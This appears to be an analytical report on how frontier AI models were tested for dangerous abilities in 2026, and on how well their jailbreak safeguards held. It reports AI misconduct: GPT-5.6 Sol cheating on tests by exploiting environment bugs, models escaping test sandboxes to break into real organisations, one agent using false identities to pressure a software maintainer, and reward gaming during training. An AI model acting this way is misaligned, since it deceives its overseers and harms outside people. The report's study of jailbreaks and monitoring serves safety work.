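Limits on access can further reduce how much testing fits in the time available. Axios found that outside researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. On AISI's "Zero Energy" range, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. With enough access to carry out all 11 completed runs at once, testers would need about two days, but one at a time the runs would take nearly three weeks. Testers with only a few days would then have to settle for one or two runs, or stop the model early and risk underestimating it.

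Harder tests are also expensive to build. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) quotes an estimate of $1,000 to $10,000 for running an advanced test on one model, and notes that developing the test costs far more. In 2026 someone asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, to make a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test using serious software flaws that nobody had published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, building a test with 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million. The testers would also have a reason to keep the flaws secret, since secret flaws are the most useful for testing, even though the people who use the software need someone to report them.

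### Testing by permission

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks outside testers get short windows and limited access because their testing is voluntary. He told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under such a voluntary arrangement in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final model, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR (2026) reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on private information.

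Governments are not necessarily in a stronger position. AISI cannot compel companies to share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Part of the reason was that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, a request it had dropped by October 11 (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). AISI could have had no pre-release testing time for a model that came out while the request was in effect.

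Testers can also lose access to one another's results. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a report that the administration had told the US government's testing body to stop publishing its findings on leading models. The body still published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, with AISI the next month. But when results stay private, other testers may have to use part of their own short testing window to reproduce them.

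### How tests wear out

AI systems now reach near-maximum scores on tests much faster than they used to. They needed about five years to surpass humans on ImageNet, an image-recognition challenge that began in 2010. Pillay contrasts this with GLUE, a 2018 language test that researchers considered solved within a year. Its harder successor lasted less than two years. In late 2024, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 25% about a month after the test was announced.

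Tests of dangerous abilities have the same problem. OpenAI's models mastered the "Zero Energy" range in less time than AISI had spent building it. Mastering the range still shows that a model has at least the skill it requires, but not how much more, which testers need to know to compare this year's model with the next.

Improvements are also harder to see when scores are high. A model that goes from 95% to 99% fails only a fifth as often, but the rise looks small. At that level, errors in the test start to matter. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, estimated that about 10% of the benchmark's problems had wrong solutions, so a model that answered everything correctly would have scored about 90%.

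Leaked answers also spoil a test, because a model can repeat them without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. Cisco had just built a new internal test for its security models because it had no better way to measure them.

Unlike saturation, which hides growth, contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. A developer that acts on an inflated score will probably add unnecessary safeguards. That seems less dangerous than staff dismissing a real high score because they suspect contamination. Epoch reduces the problem by keeping nearly all of its questions private, but this makes them harder for outsiders to check.

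### An 11-hour model or a 270-hour one?

METR could not get a usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often that the estimate depends almost entirely on how the cheating attempts are treated. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

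| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the rate METR estimated in January 2026. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores shared by OpenAI that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. That inference is sensible, but it means an independent tester relied on the company's own results for the part it most needed to check.

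Finding a bug in a test environment and exploiting it is close to what a hacker does. Counting such an attempt as a failure could therefore understate how useful Sol would be to an attacker, although it makes sense when the question is whether Sol can write the requested software.

### When testing became hazardous

Sol's cheating in METR's tests was a measurement problem, but OpenAI's models have also gone outside a test altogether. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had been taking CyberGym, a test of skill at finding software flaws, when they used a previously unknown flaw to leave their isolated environment. They then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

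In response, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to break-ins at three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all cyber evaluations that day.

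Five days later, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that several attempts had failed only because people were vigilant.

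AISI shut down the runs within about an hour of the alert. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could not resume most activity until around October 1, about nine weeks after the incident. If cyber horizons double every 4.7 months, they would have grown by more than a third in that time. AISI continued other testing during the pause, and in late September it published results from simulations for GPT-6 Astra.

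Anthropic resumed sooner. Its internal and partner-run cyber tests were both running again by August 31, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But Anthropic now also asks partners to confirm before each run that the environment is sealed, have the model look for ways out under close supervision, and check that the task is solvable. During the run, a monitor should watch the model and end the exercise if the model goes out of bounds. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has also introduced monitoring tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. These checks take hours from a testing window that may last only days, and each false alarm can spoil a good run.

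Some of the work should make results more accurate. In several of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. An agent that fails an impossible task looks less capable than it is, whether or not it also misbehaves.

The restrictions on internet access are harder to defend on accuracy grounds. AISI had allowed access because human attackers have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. In October, Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our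 evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects as minimal, but some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. A model tested offline cannot download the tools or look up the information that a criminal's copy could, so its score becomes a weaker lower bound on what it can do. Testers can recover some realism by copying useful tools and pages into the sealed environment, but this takes extra work.

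### Does it matter if a model knows?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation. It is difficult to hide a test from a model. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to conceal who was running it. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

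Models also mistake real situations for tests. During one of the July incidents, Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. When Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of harm. Its belief that it was in a test therefore does not fully explain its actions.

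For misuse, the effect depends on what the test measures. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the results are unreliable evidence of its *willingness*, including how often it would refuse a harmful request. Evidence of *ability* is more reliable. Awareness of being tested does not enable a model to complete a difficult attack, so a success still counts if the model did not cheat. A failure is less conclusive because the model may have held back. The cheating in 2026 suggests that models were mostly trying too hard to score well, but they might still hold back on a test where a high score would lead to restrictions.

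METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since it suggested that OpenAI could detect such problems. If a later model showed far fewer of them, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. Checking for such evasion requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which an outside tester with a few days and a shared connection does not have.

### Where can testers save time?

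Automation has already shortened the time it takes to run and check tests. Anthropic identified all three of its incidents within a day of starting its review of 141,006 runs. At ten minutes per run, reading them all would have taken one person about 23,500 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work. For hacking, Sperisen and colleagues' rerun with AI agents came out within a month of the human trial it updated.

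Testers can save attempts as well. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are stable. A rough calculation shows why this helps. To estimate a success rate p to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, testers need about this many attempts:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.1²

A task that the model completes half the time needs about 96 attempts, while one that it completes 95% of the time needs about 18. Giving every task 96 attempts would therefore waste most of the attempts on easy tasks. The saving from adjusting the number of attempts to each task depends on the mix of tasks, and it matters most when testers have limited access to the model.

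Building new tests automatically is much less advanced, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. According to Axios, one leading AI company suggested another option to EquiStamp, letting the company's model search the open internet for unpublished flaws. That might avoid the purchase price, but it is hard to recommend after the summer's incidents.

Starting tests earlier could save more time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should happen during training because a model can do harm before it is released. AISI takes a similar view of the timing in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), noting that risks now emerge during development. One case suggests that early checks are worthwhile. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training rewards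 and went back to a version from before the problem, losing three days of training. It could have lost much more time if it had found the fault after training ended.

That case concerned the model's behaviour, though, not its usefulness to criminals. Testing for misuse during training would give a longer warning. If the last stage of training takes two months, testers who start when it begins have two months, instead of a few days, to prepare a difficult test or alert defenders. They would still have to test the finished model, since its abilities may change. Companies would also have to give outsiders access while still developing their most valuable secrets. A developer can get some of the same benefit by delaying the release. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or offering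 models to selected partners first.

The remaining option is to reuse results when a new model closely resembles an old one. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* describes a framework under which a test is proportionate only if it is informative, a less burdensome test would not do as well, and the information justifies the burden. By that standard, repeating an eight-week laboratory trial after every minor update would be hard to justify. But similar models can differ in ways that matter, as the two versions of Mythos Preview did on "Cooling Tower". Reuse is therefore safer after a quick check for new abilities, which could show that the earlier result no longer applies. Such a check can be inexpensive. The median run on "Zero Energy" cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, so a dozen runs would cost about $2,000.

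## How quickly do safeguards improve, and how well do they hold?

When a developer finds a dangerous ability in a model that runs on its own computers, it can put several layers of safeguards between that ability and the public. The model itself is trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers check requests and answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a newer type, the activation classifier, which reads the model's internal signals as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Account monitoring looks for harmful patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal, and the company can then restrict or ban the user. The last layer is rapid response, in which OpenAI reproduces a newly reported jailbreak, blocks it and tests again.

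Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one request in a thousand gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same requests, one in ten gets through, the same as with one layer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, therefore recommends layers that examine different evidence, such as the text of a request, the model's reasoning and its internal signals.

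### What a company can change in days

Trained refusals are the slowest safeguard to change. The company has to train the model further and then test it again, because training that fixes one fault can make another worse. It can replace a classifier without retraining the model, since the two are separate, and it can change the rules for an account immediately. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its refusal test change from one day to the next, and cites this as evidence that companies keep modifying the safeguards outside the model. Companies are unlikely to be retraining large models overnight, though some of the variation could be chance, since a model may answer the same question differently each time.

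Quick fixes tend to be crude, like Fable 5's near-total block on biology questions at launch. Retraining is slow, but OpenAI has partly avoided the delay by training GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A warning from account monitoring can then change what the model refuses without more training.

The speed of repair matters as much as the strength of the safeguards. In a hypothetical example, attackers need 10 days to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many requests, and the company takes 3 days to notice and fix it. If the attackers start searching again after each fix, they have a working jailbreak for 3 days out of every 13, or 23% of the time. Doubling the search time to 20 days or halving the repair time to 1.5 days would each cut this to 13%.

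A company can't start fixing a weakness until it knows about it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe why outside researchers may delay reporting a weakness or give up on reporting it. Each company has its own reporting channel, confidentiality agreements restrict what researchers can publish, and searching for harmful outputs breaks the companies' usage policies, so a researcher may fear punishment for a helpful report. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so the article is partly a complaint from people who do this work. Still, better reporting channels look like one of the easier ways to get weaknesses fixed sooner.

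### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known measure of progress is how long experts take to get past a system's safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each system to answer requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, because a publicly known weakness still worked on it. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI also found a universal jailbreak in every other system it had tested by then.

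A rise of about 40-fold in six months is a doubling every five weeks, whereas AISI's cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 to 8 months. These rates are not directly comparable, because one measures hours of searching and the other measures task length. The earlier system was also so weak that fixing one well-known vulnerability would have greatly increased the time needed to break it. Another 40-fold rise would bring that time to about 280 hours of expert work, and this comparison does not show that developers can achieve it in another six months.

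The result also comes only from tests of biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended types. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced a "roughly 40-fold improvement" without mentioning this limit. AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily for other harms, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

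The seven-hour figure is for AISI's experts, who have had help that criminals don't get. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and access to its safety monitors' reasoning. An outsider of equal skill would probably need longer, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer. But once one person finds a jailbreak, others can use it until the company fixes it. AISI found that its jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

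Hours of human effort may also be a poor measure of how well safeguards hold once software can search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Two models broke for under $300

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding universal jailbreaks. They ran the same attacks against four leading models, using 1,000 random combinations of widely available techniques and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen. The harmful requests covered five fields of threat, which were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field.

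| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search (of 1,000) | From the expert's choices (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also overstates one result. It says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 obtained harmful information in every field, but in the technical report the expert's combinations produced no universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

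Two zeros do not show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure. When an event never happens in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its probability is roughly:

3/n

For 1,000 random combinations, that is 0.3%. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a 0.3% success rate would still mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful and expensive.

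The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified in a sample, and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and miss the 75% cut-off. The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so the results don't show how much uplift a jailbreak would give.

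The red-teamer's skill made a large difference. Random combinations succeeded 6.3% of the time against Grok 4.5, while the expert's choices succeeded 77% of the time. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 1.8% and 46%. Yet both methods ranked the ten pairs of model and field in much the same order of weakness, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A cheap automated search therefore seems to be a good way for a developer to decide what to fix first, even though it badly underestimates how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

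#### A minimum standard

FAR.AI used these attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under Version 1.0, developers should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered version of the listed techniques from reliably getting practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only protections that other developers already use and have described publicly, so a model that fails it has weaknesses that its developer could have fixed with existing methods. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI.

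Passing is less informative, because a determined expert could still jailbreak a model that meets the standard. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, including well-defended ones. Developers can also prepare for the listed techniques without becoming much better at stopping new ones, which is why FAR.AI plans to keep revising the list. Version 1.0 has the same requirements for every leading model, however dangerous its abilities. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to decide how much stronger safeguards should become as models improve.

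### How many attempts does an attacker get?

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, estimates the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. This is a smaller failure than a universal jailbreak. The tests cover 54 models and use private questions. In November 2026, Gray Swan published these scores for three new models, two from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind. The last column is calculated from the biological score.

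| Model | Chemical | Biological | Attempts for an even chance of one biological break |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 11 |

If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Even at a 2.9% break rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. In practice, an attacker can learn from failures, which raises the odds, and a company can ban the account after the fifth suspicious request, which ends the attempts. Account monitoring therefore has a large effect that a single-attempt score doesn't measure.

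A single break is also much less useful than a universal jailbreak, because a weapons project would need correct answers to many questions. Gray Swan's occasional breaks in OpenAI's newest models are compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different models and attacks, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI's safeguards got better or worse between July and November, or how much Google improved after Gemini 3.1 Pro.

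The spread between developers was wider in Gray Swan's public contest of November 16 to 27, 2026. Attempts to break OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 38-fold difference. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the other 1,179 averaged more than 130 successes each. Testing only with typical participants would have made the models look far safer than they are against the people most likely to break them.

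### Does the weakest model set the risk?

One view is that safeguards can improve as fast as capability if developers invest in them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology" and credits the two strongest models' safeguards to more than a year of steady work. AISI's evidence also suggests that effort matters more than ability. AISI found that models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition.

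FAR.AI's comparisons between model generations support the same view. It found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, or in the newer Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok's results might reflect uneven investment. Among the expert's combinations, version 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biology and version 4.5 had none, but in each of the other four fields 4.5 had about as many as 4.3 or more.

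These numbers show that good safeguards can survive a model upgrade, but not that safeguards improve as fast as capability. FAR.AI's test can no longer measure improvement in the best-defended models, since Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both scored zero. AISI's 40-fold rise does measure improvement, but it compares only two systems. Safeguards that stay equally strong may still fall behind, because the same seven-hour jailbreak allows more damage when the model is more capable.

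The opposing view is that attackers will use whichever model is easiest to break. In FAR.AI's tests of four models, breaking the weakest cost $58 and breaking the strongest cost at least $14,000, or at least 240 times as much. If the cost of breaking the strongest rose to $140,000, an attacker who could choose freely among the four would still pay $58.

This argument assumes that the weakest model is good enough for the attack. Let *L* be the ability that the attack requires, *aᵢ* the ability of model *i* and *cᵢ* the cost of breaking its safeguards. The attacker's lowest price is:

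C(L) = min {cᵢ : aᵢ ≥ L}

Suppose the $58 model can write ordinary malware, but only the $14,000 model can break into a well-defended network. If the cheaper model's next version can also break into the network, and its safeguards stay the same, the price of help with the break-in falls from $14,000 to $58 on release day. This happens even though the company behind the $14,000 model has done nothing wrong and nobody has found a new jailbreak in that model.

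The first company's safeguards were still useful because they kept the ability expensive to misuse during the months when no other model had it. AISI supports strong safeguards for the leading models because they can create an adaptation buffer, which is time to prepare before an ability becomes widely available. For abilities that many models already have, the figures better fit the view that protection is only as strong as the safeguards on the weakest model. In cybersecurity, FAR.AI put the average cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, and downloadable models can be even cheaper to misuse.

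The two views also lead to different priorities. If a dangerous ability exists in only one model, an extra month of work on that model's safeguards may protect everyone. Once several companies' models have it, that month of work would do more good at the company with the worst safeguards. FAR.AI's minimum standard is aimed at companies with weak safeguards, but adopting it is voluntary.

### Can AI speed up the repairs?

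Developers already automate much of the search for weaknesses. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks. If the work divides evenly, 1,000 of these chips would finish it in about 29 days, and 10,000 in about three. A company with enough chips can therefore shorten this search, but it can't shorten an eight-week laboratory trial the same way. OpenAI planned to continue the search after release. For GPT-6 Astra, it also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that old weaknesses had not returned.

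In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of a model. They studied ten kinds, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and used the score to choose what to try next. The agents could continue for up to 48 hours.

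The agents' methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave each person up to eight hours. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost around $128, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips used for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

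The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and some of those will have scored well by luck. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, most often by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

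A more serious limitation for misuse is that the small-model experiments checked general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but did not reject methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests. A method could therefore have reduced jailbreaks partly by making the model overcautious. Chen and colleagues added that check in their experiments on larger models. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The best resulting model scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. That is impressive for 60 hours and about 2,400 training examples, but the score doesn't show how much of the improvement was in resisting jailbreaks.

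The agents worked only on training, so the study doesn't show how much AI speeds up work on classifiers or account monitoring, the layers that companies can change fastest. They also needed an existing test to check whether a method had worked. If attackers find a kind of jailbreak that no test covers, someone has to discover it and build a test before the agents can start. Chen and colleagues expect this sort of work to slow as models take on tasks that last for days, because each experiment will take longer. They worry that safety research could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

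## What happened when models crossed a danger threshold?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google added biology safeguards in 2025 before they knew whether their models needed them. In April 2026 Anthropic did not release a model with strong hacking skills to the public, and that August OpenAI slowed work on one of its own. These dates show how long safeguards took, although companies publish the date of an announcement more often than the date of the first worrying test.

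### Biology in 2025

Anthropic saw the first signs that its models were approaching a danger threshold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below the threshold but had improved on related test tasks, and that Anthropic expected later models to come close. The company decided to put stronger protections on its next leading model even if tests had not yet shown a need for them.

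That model, Claude Opus 4, came out about three months later. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the announcement to May 22. Opus 4 had classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had already tested the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by offering outside researchers rewards for universal jailbreaks.

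Anthropic still didn't know whether Opus 4 needed these measures. The model clearly outperformed its predecessor, and some outside red-teamers found it different in kind from anything they had tested. Anthropic added that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. For example, the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which some participants used Opus 4, came out 272 days after the launch and were too imprecise to settle whether the models helped.

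OpenAI also prepared early. On June 18, 2025, it warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that coming models would reach "High" in biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats. It had already put early versions of its safeguards on models such as o3, which it judged to be below that level. An OpenAI staff member told Axios in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the safeguards would need "near perfection". By that December, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so the industry was well short of that standard.

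OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for a user, on July 17, 2025, 29 days after the warning (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). OpenAI treated it as High without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the agent got four of ten questions right on one hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for o3. Ten questions are too few to establish much, but the result was a reason for caution.

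Google previewed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on May 20, according to TechTarget's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think explained*, and released it on August 1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states that the model had enough knowledge of some weapons scenarios to set off an early alert, and that the company needed more study to tell whether the model had reached the actual threshold. Google added filters, monitoring and account bans before release. It gives no date for the alert, so its response may have taken more or less than the 73 days between preview and release.

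Outside reactions to OpenAI's launch were mixed. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique by the creator of the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether its security controls met its own High standard. It added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. Both assessments can be right, since a company can act at the right time without giving outsiders a way to check what it did.

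The question about novices remained open in September 2026. Nearly 14 months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still calls it a precaution to treat a model as High in biology, and notes that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Refusals now make the tests harder to interpret. On 60 questions about hands-on know-how, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. Counting every refusal as correct, as OpenAI does to be cautious, raises the score to 90%. Whether the model passed therefore depends on how it would have answered the questions it refused.

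### Mythos Preview and the nine-week gap

Anthropic had no such safeguards ready for hacking when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It first wanted better ways to detect and block dangerous outputs, and intended to try them on a less risky Opus model.

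Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. On June 2 it announced places for about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

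Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the first AI company to limit a new model in this way, and that OpenAI was planning a similar limited product. The independent developer Simon Willison accepted Anthropic's reasoning in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), and understood the restriction as a way to give the whole software industry time to prepare.

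Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). That was 63 days after the April 7 announcement. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so the time from first evidence to public release was probably closer to three months.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with the safeguards it had lacked in April. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that the model rejected risky requests in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity and sent users to another model, at first Opus 4.8. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes an Anthropic executive calling the release "deliberately more conservative", which is consistent with its near-total block on biology questions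 at launch.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also came out in April, and it matched Mythos Preview's first result on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network. By that one measure, comparable ability had reached the public, behind OpenAI's safeguards, within about three weeks. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted security companies and researchers. Glasswing's partners still had a head start over anyone who would have needed to break GPT-5.5's safeguards first, but withholding Mythos Preview delayed the public release of comparable ability by much less than nine weeks.

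Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. They differ mainly in their safeguards, so a good universal jailbreak for Fable 5.2 could give an attacker many of the capabilities that vetting is meant to restrict.

### Astra, from suspicion to release

OpenAI had expected a similar problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025 and 76% in November, and that the company warned of future models reaching the "High" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. Six months later, its tests of an unreleased model called Astra pointed to the next level, "Critical".

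A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the definition if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

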